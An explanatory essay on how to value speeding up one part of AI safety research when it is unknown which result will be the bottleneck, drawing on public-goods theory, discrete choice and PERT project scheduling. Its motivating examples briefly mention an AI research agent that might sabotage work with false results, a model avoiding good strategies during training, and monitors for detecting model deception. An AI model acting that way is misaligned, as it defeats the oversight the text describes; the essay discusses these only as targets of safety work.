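# The expected value of speeding up one part of AI safety research when the bottleneck is uncertain

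## What it means to speed up one component

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers often work toward a particular result, such as a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. A safe system may depend on several such results, and nobody can predict with much confidence when each will be ready. Anyone with spare money or staff therefore has to choose which result to speed up without knowing which will be the bottleneck. A common way to compare these choices is by expected value, the average of the possible gains weighted by their probabilities.

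Suppose a developer needs three safety results before it can deploy a new model, and a separate team is working on each. One team could finish a month early with funding for more researchers. How much would saving that month be worth if nobody knows which of the three results will come last?

If one team finishes a month early, the developer can start a month sooner, provided that the team's result would otherwise have come last by a month or more. If it would have come last by only ten days, the developer gains ten days and then waits for another team. If another team would have come last anyway, the early result goes unused for an extra month and the developer starts no sooner. The value of the month therefore depends on how likely it is that everyone would end up waiting for this team.

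### Components, approaches and the finish date

A *component* is a research result that safety may depend on. An *approach* is one of several rival ways to obtain the same component. Each component or approach has an *arrival time*, the uncertain date when it is ready for use. A *speed-up* is how much earlier extra work makes that date. The *finish date* is when the research portfolio delivers what the developer needs. The *bottleneck* is the component or approach whose arrival sets the finish date.

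In the *weakest-link case* the developer needs every component, so the finish date F is the latest of the arrival times:

F = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

In the *best-shot case* any one approach is enough, and the finish date is the earliest arrival time:

F = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

"Bottleneck" is a slightly awkward word for the best-shot case, where the item that sets the date is the quickest one, but it is handy to have one word for both. With known dates the arithmetic is trivial. Let items A, B and C be due in months 20, 24 and 30, and bring one of them forward by a month:

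| Item brought forward | Finish date if all three are necessary | Finish date if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 30 | Month 20 |
| A, from 20 to 19 | Month 30 | Month 19 |
| B, from 24 to 23 | Month 30 | Month 20 |
| C, from 30 to 29 | Month 29 | Month 20 |

A month of progress on C is worth a full month in one column and nothing in the other, while a month of progress on B is worth nothing in either. In practice, the dates are unknown, so a funder can only estimate how likely each row is to matter.

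*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear AI safety example of the weakest-link case. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system should be safe for a particular use, and gives evidence for each step. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judges between them. The developer then has to defend four claims, and the argument fails if any one of them fails: that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play, that a system that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction will not rise during use, and that the setting can tolerate that many errors.

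Supporting those claims requires solving research problems. One is to find a debate format in which a false but hard-to-refute argument does not win. Another is to obtain "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not avoiding good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. If the debate format were ready in two years and the guarantees in four, the safety case could not be completed for four years, and finishing the format sooner would not change that.

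Detecting deception is an example of the best-shot case. One approach is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Another is a black-box monitor, which uses only what the model writes and does. The developer needs only one of them to be reliable enough, but it is hard to say which will be first. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes direct comparisons as mixed: probes matched or beat monitors on many tasks, but methods that use a model's internals gave no measurable help to an AI agent auditing models for misalignment. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that an earlier kind of probe often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

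A portfolio can contain both cases. Buhl and colleagues need exploration guarantees as well as everything else, so progress elsewhere can't replace them. But they list six early ideas for getting those guarantees, such as training a second model to predict the gain from further exploration, and one good idea might be enough. People disagree about which case AI safety as a whole is closer to.

### Where the two names come from

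The names come from the economics of public goods, which benefit a whole group no matter who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available to the group is the sum of its members' contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules apply in some important situations. Under the weakest-link rule the group gets only the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction, restates the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ.

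His best-known illustration, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is the low-lying island of Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. The best-shot rule suits a group seeking a single great prize that any member's attempt might secure.

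Hirshleifer used the two rules to study free riding, which means leaving others to contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who skimps on his part of the dyke floods his own house too, so he gains little by free riding. When one success is enough for everybody, as under the best-shot rule, each person has a strong reason to let somebody else try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction in the laboratory and, as expected, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Hirshleifer also thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his part.

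Hirshleifer's rules apply to amounts, such as the heights of dykes. For research, the quantities are arrival dates, so the lowest dyke corresponds to the *latest* date and the minimum becomes a maximum. Hirshleifer also asked what self-interested people would contribute, whereas here a funder who cares about the whole outcome asks where one more month of progress does the most good.

Brooks objects, however, that an islander could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The island is a true weakest-link case only if nobody can protect his own land this way. A missing safety component raises the same doubt, since a developer might find some other protection that makes it unnecessary. Hirshleifer also allowed for intermediate cases, in which the group's total is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked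 from smallest to largest. In the pure weakest-link case, all the weight is on the smallest.

### Why research counts as time gained

If a problem is soluble and people want the answer, somebody will usually solve it eventually. Extra work then makes the solution arrive sooner, so its effect can be measured in months. Its benefit is whatever the world gains by having the solution during those months. Whoever funds a cure, for example, should get credit for the good it does before someone else would have found it, rather than for all the good it ever does.

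Some large funders already reason this way. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) explains that its staff credit research grants with making technologies arrive sooner, mostly by two to seven years, rather than with creating technologies that would otherwise never have existed. One grant paid for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. The staff estimated that the drug, if it worked, would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, and that the grant would bring its adoption forward by one year. They therefore counted one year of prevented deaths and multiplied it by a 40% chance that the trials would succeed. Looking back more than a year later, they thought three years would have been a better guess than one, and 30% better than 40%. The speed-up was the less reliable estimate, and the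 result is directly proportional to it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a general version in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In this version, a problem is solved once total spending reaches some unknown threshold. Suppose that this would happen in year n, when the world is spending R(n) dollars a year on the problem. An extra dollar today leaves others one dollar less to spend before reaching the threshold, so they reach it 1/R(n) years sooner.

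The added effort can be measured in researcher-years instead of money. If twelve researchers are working on a component in the year they finish it, one additional researcher-year brings the finish forward by a twelfth of a year, which is the month in the opening example.

Let B(n) be the benefit, in present value, of having the solution a year earlier, and p(n) the probability that the solution comes in year n. The expected value of the extra dollar is then the sum over all years:

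Σ p(n) × B(n) / R(n)

To get a usable number out of this, Cotton-Barratt adds three simplifications. The yearly benefit B is constant in present value. Spending grows at a steady rate. And each doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring success, up to some limit, which is his way of expressing that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the difficulty. Faster growth in spending makes success likelier in any given year, but it also means that a dollar buys less time when success comes. The two effects roughly cancel, and the growth rate drops out:

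value of an extra dollar ≈ p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

Here R(0) is current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y.

His example is nuclear fusion. A follow-up post, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, shows where the inputs came from. A quick search turned up $1.5 billion of yearly spending, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for effort that does not appear as money. The yearly benefit of $1,000 billion was guesswork, a little over 1% of the world economy. He put the chance of success at 50% by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. So an extra dollar is worth

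(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22

When yearly spending is $5 billion, one dollar brings fusion power forward by about six thousandths of a second. At $1,000 billion a year, having fusion power that much sooner is worth $200. The formula reduces this to $22 because success may never come, and because yearly spending will probably have risen by the time it does, so the dollar will have bought less time.

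The estimate is rough, but it is not very sensitive to its least certain input, the amount of spending needed for success. If success required a thousand times past spending instead of a hundred, the estimate would fall only to about $14. An error in B or R(0) would change the result by the same factor as the error.

A more important assumption is what Cotton-Barratt calls "unresponsive funding", meaning that until somebody solves the problem, other funders carry on exactly as they would have done. He says this could be wrong in either direction. Early progress might attract money to a field, in which case an added dollar would bring the solution forward by more than the formula predicts. Or other funders might see that the best opportunities have gone and put in less. If they withdrew a dollar for every dollar added, the solution would come no sooner. He thought the assumption was approximately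 right but hoped to find data on it.

### What the model leaves out

In the fusion example, the benefits begin on the day somebody solves the problem, which is reasonable if the problem stands alone. But if fusion power also needed a new material for the reactor wall, and that material arrived ten years after everything else, a dollar spent on finishing the rest of the reactor sooner would be worth nothing. This would be true even if every input to the formula were correct, because the formula has terms for when the solution arrives and what it is worth, but none for whether anybody can use it yet. In the best-shot case, the formula instead omits the possibility that a rival approach has already delivered the same thing, which may make the solution worthless.

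In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt noted that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so that progress on the others helps very little. He was warning against judging the whole problem by its first few parts, and he did not estimate the value of each part separately.

Treating safety as a single quantity also hides the problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the value of delaying AI development by a month, rather than speeding up safety research by a month. In his model, safety knowledge is one stock that grows steadily, and each month of research at the normal rate lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. He finds a delay valuable largely because it gives that stock more time to grow. In his illustrative calibration, one more month of delay at full racing speed removes about 6% of the total risk of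 catastrophe, summed month by month. Every month of safety work helps in such a model, but if safety depends on separate components, some months are wasted, and a funder would want to know in advance which ones are likely to be.

Valuing a speed-up requires a measure of what it achieves for the portfolio as a whole. One measure is the expected change in the finish date, meaning how much sooner, on average, everything necessary will be ready. It suits results such as fusion power or a tuberculosis drug, which provide benefits for as long as people have them, because each month gained is worth about as much as any other. The other measure is the change in the probability of finishing before a *deadline*, the date after which a safety result comes too late to matter, such as the day a developer releases a system that needed the protection. The two measures can disagree sharply. Moving the finish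 date from month 30 to month 29 is a gain of one month by the first measure. By the second, it matters only if the deadline falls between those two dates, so it has no value if the deadline is in month 24.

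## Why a small speed-up is worth the chance of being the bottleneck

When the components' arrival times are unknown, the expected gain from a small speed-up to one of them is the time saved multiplied by the chance that it is the bottleneck. If a component has a 30% chance of coming last, saving a month on it brings the finish date forward by 0.3 months on average, or about nine days, although the actual gain will usually be a whole month or nothing.

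### Deriving the rule

In the weakest-link case, let Tᵢ be the arrival time of component i and M the latest arrival time among the others, so the finish date is the later of Tᵢ and M. Suppose extra work makes component i arrive earlier by d without changing when the others arrive. If another component would have come last anyway, the finish date doesn't change. If component i would have come last by at least d, the finish date is earlier by the full d. If it would have come last by less than d, the finish date is earlier by only Tᵢ − M.

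This partial gain hardly matters when d is small. Halving d roughly halves the chance that component i comes last by less than d, and it also halves the most that the funder can lose when this happens. The expected loss therefore shrinks with the square of d, while the expected gain shrinks only in proportion to d. For a small enough d,

expected gain ≈ d × P(Tᵢ is the latest)

An exact version treats the speed-up as a series of thin slices:

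expected gain = ∫₀ᵈ P(Tᵢ − M > s) ds

Each slice is worth the chance that component i would still finish last after all the earlier slices. That chance falls as the component finishes earlier, so the simple rule overstates the gain, slightly for small speed-ups and sometimes badly for large ones.

The best-shot case works in much the same way. If approach i would have come first anyway, bringing it forward by d brings the finish date forward by d. If a rival would have come first, the speed-up gains nothing unless it is enough for approach i to overtake, which is unlikely when d is small. So

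expected gain ≈ d × P(Tᵢ is the earliest)

Here the rule slightly understates the gain instead of overstating it, because a speed-up can turn a runner-up into the winner.

An item's *bottleneck probability* is the chance that it sets the finish date. This is the chance that it arrives last when every component is necessary, or first when any one approach is enough. If no two items arrive at exactly the same moment, exactly one sets the finish date, so the bottleneck probabilities sum to one. Bringing every item forward by a day shows the same thing. The finish date then moves by exactly one day, whatever the dates are, so the separate gains must add up to one day.

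Uncertainty about the dates therefore divides a fixed total value among the components. If a funder knows which of ten components will come last, saving a day on that one moves the finish date a day earlier, and saving a day on any other has no effect. If the funder thinks all ten are equally likely to come last, saving a day on any one of them is worth a tenth of a day on average. New information can raise the value of speeding up one component only by lowering the value of speeding up others.

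### The same rule in the theory of choice

Economists know this result as the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem. Sørensen and Fosgerau (2020), in *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less*, trace the name to papers by Williams (1977) and by Daly and Zachary (1978). The theorem belongs to discrete choice theory, which models how people pick one option from several, such as travelling by car, bus or train. Each option i has a utility uᵢ + εᵢ. The fixed part uᵢ reflects things like the fare and journey time, and the random part εᵢ varies from person to person and day to day. The traveller takes the option with the highest total.

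Let E(u) be the expected utility of the best option, averaged over the random parts. Müller, Nesterov and Shikhman (2019), in *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex*, state the theorem as

∂E/∂uᵢ = P(option i has the highest utility)

Suppose the bus becomes slightly better. People who take the bus gain the whole improvement, people who drive gain nothing, and almost nobody is close enough to indifferent to switch. The average gain is therefore the size of the improvement multiplied by the share of people who take the bus. We get the rule for the weakest-link case if we replace utilities with arrival times and the best option with the latest component. We get the best-shot case if we also reverse the sign of every date, so that the earliest date becomes the highest number.

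The theorem allows the random parts to depend on one another. Müller and colleagues assume only that these parts have finite averages and a continuous joint distribution that covers all possible values, which rules out ties. This matters for research because a shortage of computing power could delay several components at once. Such dependence may change a component's probability of being the bottleneck, but a small speed-up of d is still worth d times that probability.

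### Three components due in 6, 8 and 10 years

Suppose that safety depends on components A, B and C, with typical dates 6, 8 and 10 years from now. To calculate the chance that each comes last, we need a distribution for the errors around those dates. The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it leads to a simple formula. It also has a longer tail on the late side, which seems about right for research. The chance that component i is ready by time t is

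P(Tᵢ ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−(t − mᵢ)/b))

Here mᵢ is the most likely date, and the scale b sets how far the actual date may stray from it. With b = 4 years, the standard deviation is about 5.1 years. Component A is most likely to arrive around year 6, but it has a 31% chance of being unfinished in year 10. (It also has a 1% chance of arriving before today, which is an artefact of the distribution and makes little difference.)

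If the errors are independent, the chance that all three components are ready by time t is the product of the three separate chances:

P(F ≤ t) = exp(−S × exp(−t/b)), where S = exp(m_A/b) + exp(m_B/b) + exp(m_C/b)

This is another Gumbel distribution, with the same scale and a most likely date of b × ln S. The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577b above its most likely value, so the expected finish date is b × ln S + 0.577b. The rule says that the bottleneck probability is the rate at which this expected date changes with mᵢ. Taking the derivative gives

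P(component i is last) = exp(mᵢ/b) / S

*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) gives the same formula for b = 1, which is the standard "softmax" function in machine learning. The exponentials for the three components are 4.48, 7.39 and 12.18, which add up to 24.05.

| Component | Typical date | Chance of being last | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
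| A | Year 6 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| B | Year 8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C | Year 10 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

(The chances of being last add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Saving a month on A, the "fastest" component, still gains 0.19 of a month, or almost six days. A planner who looked only at the typical dates would miss this gain, because A is four years ahead of C. A month saved on A is worth 37% as much as a month saved on C, so it is the better choice if it takes less than 37% of the resources needed to save a month on C. A month is a small enough speed-up for the rule to be accurate here, since the rule gives a gain of 0.186 months for A and the exact gain is 0.185.

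The last column of the table applies if A, B and C are rival approaches and any one of them is enough. Its chances can be derived from the softmax formula. A comes later than B with probability 0.38, later than C with probability 0.27, and later than both with probability 0.19, so the chance that A comes first is 1 − 0.38 − 0.27 + 0.19 = 0.54. With the same dates and uncertainty, A is now the most valuable to speed up and C the least.

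A arrives after 8.3 years on average, B after 10.3 and C after 12.3, but in the weakest-link case the expected wait for all three is 15.0 years. C often comes last, and when it is early, A or B may well be late.

### Project planning and the criticality index

Planners of large projects ran into this gap in the late 1950s, when the US Navy was developing Polaris, a nuclear missile launched from submarines. The Navy's Special Projects Office wanted a way to schedule research whose duration nobody could predict, and it produced the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling* (Möhring, 2012) describes the technique. A PERT planner draws the project as a network of tasks, in which some tasks cannot start until others have finished. The project takes as long as the longest path through the network, called the critical path.

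PERT treated the duration of each task as random, but planners usually replaced each duration with its average before looking for the longest path. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in the early 1960s that this always gives an optimistic estimate, unless one path is certain to be the longest. In Möhring's example, several tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take any time between 0 and 2 years. If every task takes its average time, the project takes one year. But with eight such tasks, the chance that all finish within a year is 1 in 256.

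Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, objected to the idea that a project has a single critical path, because any of several paths may turn out to be the longest, depending on how long the tasks take. He proposed giving each task a "criticality index", the probability that it lies on the longest path, and thought this would be a better guide to how much attention a manager should give the task. In one of his examples, a task that was not on the planned critical path was on the longest path 72% of the time, while the tasks on the planned path were on the longest path only 27% of the time. Several parallel tasks depended on the task left off the planned path, and any of them could run late.

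A project network is the general form of the weakest-link case:

finish date = the largest, over all paths, of the total duration of the tasks on the path

The example with A, B and C is a network in which each path has only one task. Krivulin (1993), in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures*, gives a slightly richer example with six tasks. Task 1 comes before everything else and task 6 comes after everything else. In between, task 4 has to wait for tasks 2 and 3, while task 5 has to wait only for task 3. If τⱼ is the duration of task j, the project takes

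τ₁ + max(max(τ₂, τ₃) + τ₄, τ₃ + τ₅) + τ₆

The three paths through this network are 1–2–4–6, 1–3–4–6 and 1–3–5–6. Suppose, for illustration, that their probabilities of being the longest are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* (1985) defines a task's criticality index as the sum of these probabilities over the paths that contain the task. Shortening a task by a small amount d shortens every path through it by d, so the expected gain is d times the task's index.

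| Task | Paths that contain it | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1–2–4–6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1–3–4–6 and 1–3–5–6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1–2–4–6 and 1–3–4–6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1–3–5–6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | All three | 1.0 |

A day saved on task 1 or task 6 always saves a full day overall. These indices add up to four because every path has four tasks; only the indices for whole paths must add up to one. When tasks must follow one another, the value of saving time on one does not reduce the value of saving time on the others. If component C in the earlier example requires a year of theory and then a year of experiments, a month saved on either stage is worth 0.51 months, and a month saved on both is worth about twice that.

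Data from real projects also suggest that the planned critical path is a poor guide. In *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022), Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues at the company Nodes & Links studied 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 tasks per schedule. The share of tasks on the planned critical path fell roughly as n^−0.79, where n is the number of tasks in the schedule. At that rate, a schedule with 10,000 tasks has fewer than three times as many tasks on the planned critical path as a schedule with 100.

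Vazquez and colleagues then counted the tasks that ran late enough to use up their slack, the time a task can slip without delaying the end of the project. The structure of the whole network predicted this number better than the planned critical path did. When a late task held up fewer than one other task on average, less than 1% of tasks used up their slack. Above that threshold the share rose, reaching 15% in some projects. They found no relationship between the number and how many tasks were on the critical path or how easily delays spread from one task to the next, though it should have risen with both if the path were the main source of trouble.

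They conclude that beyond a certain level of complexity "the critical path becomes irrelevant". This is true of the critical path in the plan, but the path that turns out to be the longest still sets the finish date, by definition. They did not estimate criticality indices, and construction is more predictable than research, so the study does not test the rule directly. But it supports Van Slyke's complaint that planners who watch only one path will miss many of the delays that matter.

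### Why planners simulate

The calculation is easy for a few independent components in parallel, because the chance that all of them are ready by a given date is the product of their separate chances. It is much harder for a general network, because the paths share tasks, which makes their lengths dependent on each other, and because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

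Jane Hagstrom proved in 1988 that computing the expected length of a project is "#P-complete", even if every task has only two possible durations (Möhring 2001, *Scheduling under Uncertainty*). This means it is as hard as a large class of counting problems, such as counting the routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. If a method were always exact and reasonably fast, then P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Meyer, Esparza and Offtermatt (2018), in *Computing the Expected Execution Time of Probabilistic Workflow Nets*, proved a similar result for models of business processes, even when every step takes either no time or one unit of time.

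These results concern the worst case. Meyer and colleagues also wrote an exact algorithm and ran it on 642 business processes from a standard collection, and each took at most a few milliseconds. A research portfolio with a dozen components is unlikely to be difficult for a computer.

For larger networks, planners can use simulation. The computer draws a random duration for every task, finds the longest path, records which tasks are on it, and repeats this with new durations. The share of runs in which a task is on the longest path is an estimate of its criticality index. Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 runs are enough to bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. In 1963, simulating a network of 200 tasks took 5 to 20 minutes on an IBM 7090, depending on the distributions.

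A planner could also simulate the project with and without a speed-up and compare the average finish dates. For n tasks this takes n + 1 sets of runs, and random noise can easily hide a small difference. Krivulin showed that one set is enough. In each run, slightly shortening a task on the longest path brings the finish date forward by the same amount, while shortening any other task has no effect. Each task therefore scores 1 or 0 in each run, and its average score is an unbiased estimate of the value of speeding it up, provided that the durations are independent and vary continuously.

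Simulation still depends on estimates of how long each task will take. Van Slyke noted that planners often have to ask for estimates of tasks nobody has attempted, and that simulation needs the full shape of each distribution, while the usual PERT method needed only an average and a variance. But when he ran the same network with three differently shaped distributions for the durations, the same tasks had high criticality indices each time, even though the expected length of the project varied from 67 to 72 to 78 time units. If this holds more generally, a funder may be able to tell which components deserve a speed-up without being able to predict when the work will be finished.

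### When a speed-up moves other components

The derivation assumed that bringing one component forward leaves the others where they were. In practice, teams often compete for the same people and equipment. *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues, 2021) points to evidence that task durations in real projects depend on one another when tasks share resources or when the same adverse event hits all of them. A planner can allow for this dependence by drawing linked durations in the simulation, but that does not cover the case where the speed-up itself moves other components' dates.

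In that case, the funder has to add up the effects. If an intervention brings each component j forward by a small amount dⱼ, which is negative for a delay, and pⱼ is that component's bottleneck probability, then

expected gain ≈ Σ dⱼ × pⱼ

Suppose the team working on C finishes a month early by hiring people away from B, which then finishes a month late. The gain is 0.51 − 0.31 = 0.20 months, less than half the 0.51 months gained if B were unaffected. If the team working on A hires people away from C with the same effect, the overall finish date is about a third of a month later, even though A is ahead of schedule. But a software tool that saves every team a month brings the finish date forward by a full month, whichever component is last.

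### When two components arrive together

Exact ties are common in plans that give dates in whole years. Suppose two necessary components will each take either one year or two, independently and with equal probability. They tie half the time, and each is strictly last a quarter of the time. Saving a day on only one component is worth a quarter of a day on average, because in a tie the other component still causes the same delay. Saving a day on both is worth a full day, twice the sum of the separate gains.

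If one of the components instead slips by a day, the finish date slips whenever that component was last or tied for last, so the expected delay is three quarters of a day. Sørensen and Fosgerau extended the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem to cover ties by replacing the single derivative with a range of values. Here the range runs from a quarter, for a small speed-up, to three quarters, for a small delay. Planners therefore have to check how their software counts ties. *Determining the K Most Critical Paths in PERT Networks* (1984) counts a path as critical if it is at least as long as every other, which would give each component an index of three quarters. That index is correct for a delay but three times too high for a speed-up.

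Using more precise dates removes ties that come from rounding, but not ties that come from a shared cause. Krivulin gives an example of two quantities that each vary continuously but are equal in every outcome. Similarly, two safety teams might be waiting for access to the same new model and each need three months with it, so they would finish on the same day whenever it arrived. If both results are necessary, a grant that saves only one team a month gains nothing. A funder who assessed the two applications separately would therefore reject both, although funding both would gain a month. If either result is enough, one grant gains the whole month and the second adds nothing.

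## When to concentrate effort and when to spread it

The expected value of a small speed-up to one component is the time saved multiplied by the probability that the component is the bottleneck. This rule can mislead a funder who wants to save two years instead of a month, because a speed-up that large changes the probability. Once the component that seemed most likely to finish last has been sped up by a year, another may be more likely to finish last, and speeding up that one might then be worth more.

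### Diminishing and increasing returns

The exact gain from a speed-up of d adds up thin slices of time, and one formula covers both cases:

expected gain = ∫₀ᵈ P(item i sets the finish date after a speed-up of s) ds

To set the finish date, a necessary component has to come last and a rival approach has to come first.

Speeding up a necessary component has diminishing returns (the gain is *concave*), because each increment of effort makes that component less likely to finish last, so the next increment is worth less. Returns increase (the gain is *convex*) when the effort goes to one of several rival approaches, because each increment makes that approach more likely to finish first.

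Suppose two items are both known to be due in month 24, and a funder can buy a total of two months of speed-up. If both items are necessary, speeding up one by two months leaves the finish date at month 24, while speeding up each by one month moves it to month 23. If either item alone is enough, speeding up one by two months moves the finish date to month 22, while speeding up each by one month only moves it to month 23.

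Uncertainty about the dates reduces the contrast. The table below is for three identical items with independent errors and a Gumbel scale of 4 years, as in the earlier example.

| Total speed-up to allot | Gain if all are necessary and one gets everything | Gain if any one is enough and one gets everything | Gain from an even split, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31 years | 0.36 years | 0.33 years |
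| 2 years | 0.56 years | 0.78 years | 0.67 years |
| 4 years | 0.95 years | 1.81 years | 1.33 years |
| 8 years | 1.36 years | 4.56 years | 2.67 years |

The second column is 4 × ln(3 / (2 + e^(−d/4))), and the third is 4 × ln((2 + e^(d/4)) / 3). The third uses a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, with the longer tail on the early side, to keep the formula simple. With the late-tailed version, two years on one approach gains 0.81 years instead of 0.78. An even split brings every date forward by the same amount, so it gains exactly a third of the total in both cases.

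The choice between concentrating effort and spreading it makes a difference of only about ten days when there is one year to allot, but more than a year when there are eight. If all three components are necessary, saving time on one of them can gain at most 1.62 years, because the other two still have to be finished. The best-shot case has no such limit, and once one approach is far ahead of the others, each further year saved on it gains almost a full year.

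These results do not depend on the Gumbel distribution. Müller and colleagues state the general result that the expected maximum of several uncertain quantities is a convex function of their typical values. To see why, we can compare any two spending plans with a compromise that gives each item the average of its two speed-ups. However the dates turn out, each item then arrives halfway between its dates under the two plans. If all the items are necessary, the last one arrives no later than the average of the two plans' finish dates, so the compromise does at least as well as the plans do on average. If any one item is enough, the first one arrives no earlier than that average, so the compromise never beats the better of the two plans in expectation.

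If time on each approach has a constant price, any plan that spreads money over several approaches is a weighted average of plans that each fund only one. In the best-shot case, some single-approach plan is therefore at least as good as spreading the money, even if the arrival times depend on one another.

The funder still has to choose which approach to speed up, and the current bottleneck probabilities may favor the wrong one. Suppose approaches A, B and C have typical dates 6, 8 and 10 years away, again with the mirror-image distribution, and speeding up B by a year costs two thirds as much as speeding up A by a year. A budget that buys one year on A, or a year and a half on B, gains 0.54 years if spent on A and 0.52 if spent on B. With four times the budget, A gains 2.50 years and B gains 2.91. B's lower cost matters more when the budget is large enough to make B's typical date earlier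 than A's.

### Levelling the dates of necessary components

Diminishing returns favour spreading effort over necessary components, but not necessarily in equal shares. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example are now all necessary, with equally uncertain dates and chances of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51 of finishing last. If speeding up any of them by a month costs the same, the money should go to C until its typical date matches B's, and then to both B and C until their dates match A's. If the budget covers four years of speed-up in total, A gets none, B gets one year and C gets three, which leaves their typical dates at 6, 7 and 7 years.

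| Total speed-up to allot | Best plan for A, B and C | Gain from best plan | Gain if C gets everything | Gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0, 0 and 2 years | 0.89 years | 0.89 years | 0.67 years |
| 4 years | 0, 1 and 3 years | 1.63 years | 1.54 years | 1.33 years |
| 6 years | 0, 2 and 4 years | 2.33 years | 2.00 years | 2.00 years |
| 9 years | 1, 3 and 5 years | 3.33 years | 2.41 years | 3.00 years |

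A funder should sometimes concentrate effort even when speeding up any of the components would have some value. A month saved on A has some value from the start, because A might come last, but a funder with less than six years to allot should give none of them to A. With two years or less, the best plan puts everything on one component. A funder with a small budget should therefore concentrate on the slowest item when every item is necessary (the weakest-link case) and on the fastest when any one item is enough (the best-shot case).

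Unequal prices change the order. If a month on C costs twice as much as a month on B, then C offers 0.51 / 2 ≈ 0.25 months of expected progress for the price of a month on B, while B offers 0.31. The money should go to B first, even though C is more likely to come last. *Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and Marcus, 2021) reports the general condition, which Bowman published in 1994. In the best plan, every task that the planner has shortened but could still shorten further gives the same gain per dollar.

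Bowman also gave a procedure for finding such a plan. It spends the budget in small portions, each on the task with the highest gain per dollar at that point, and then moves money between tasks to correct earlier choices. Wan and colleagues tested this procedure and a faster one of their own on randomly generated projects. The planner could cut any task's average duration by up to 80%, and the budget was a fifth of the cost of cutting every task that far. In a project with 60 tasks and exponentially distributed durations, Bowman's procedure reduced the expected length from 347 to 209 time units, and theirs reduced it to 210. Spending the same budget to shorten every task by an equal percentage would have cut each by 16% and reduced the expected length to about 292, less than half the reduction either procedure achieved.

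Levelling also gets more expensive as it goes on. Once two components have the same known finish date, the planner has to pay to shorten both by a day to finish one day sooner. Luo, Jin and Ye (2024) prove in *Simple k-crashing Plan with a Good Approximation Ratio* that, for whole project networks with fixed durations, finishing k days sooner costs at least k times as much as the cheapest way to finish one day sooner.

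The obvious way to save k days is to buy the cheapest single day, then the next cheapest, and so on. Luo and colleagues show that this can cost more than the best plan, but never more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times as much. For five days, the limit is about 2.3 times. One weakness of the method is that it never undoes a purchase, even if later ones make it unnecessary. Exact methods have existed since 1961, when Fulkerson and Kelley independently published essentially the same one.

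### How far to shorten one task

Wan and Fu (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks*, warn planners against shortening a critical task too far. A high criticality index helps planners choose which task to shorten, but it doesn't show by how much. After a large enough cut, the task will probably no longer be on the longest path, and any further time saved on it will usually be wasted.

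Wan and Fu's example has five tasks. Task 2 runs in parallel with tasks 1 and 3, which are done one after the other and together take 25 time units on average. Task 5 starts when both branches are complete. Task 4 runs in parallel with tasks 3 and 5, but is so short that it almost never affects the total time. Each task's duration has a standard deviation of 2. If task 2 takes 35 units on average, it is on the longest path more than 99% of the time. Wan and Fu found that its average could fall to 26.8 before this probability dropped below 70%.

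The integral shows that the gains from shortening task 2 shrink quickly. Cutting it by 8.2 units, from 35 to 26.8, brings the expected finish forward by about 7.5 units. A second cut of the same size brings it forward by only about 2.4 more, compared with the 5.7 a planner would expect from multiplying 8.2 by the 70% probability.

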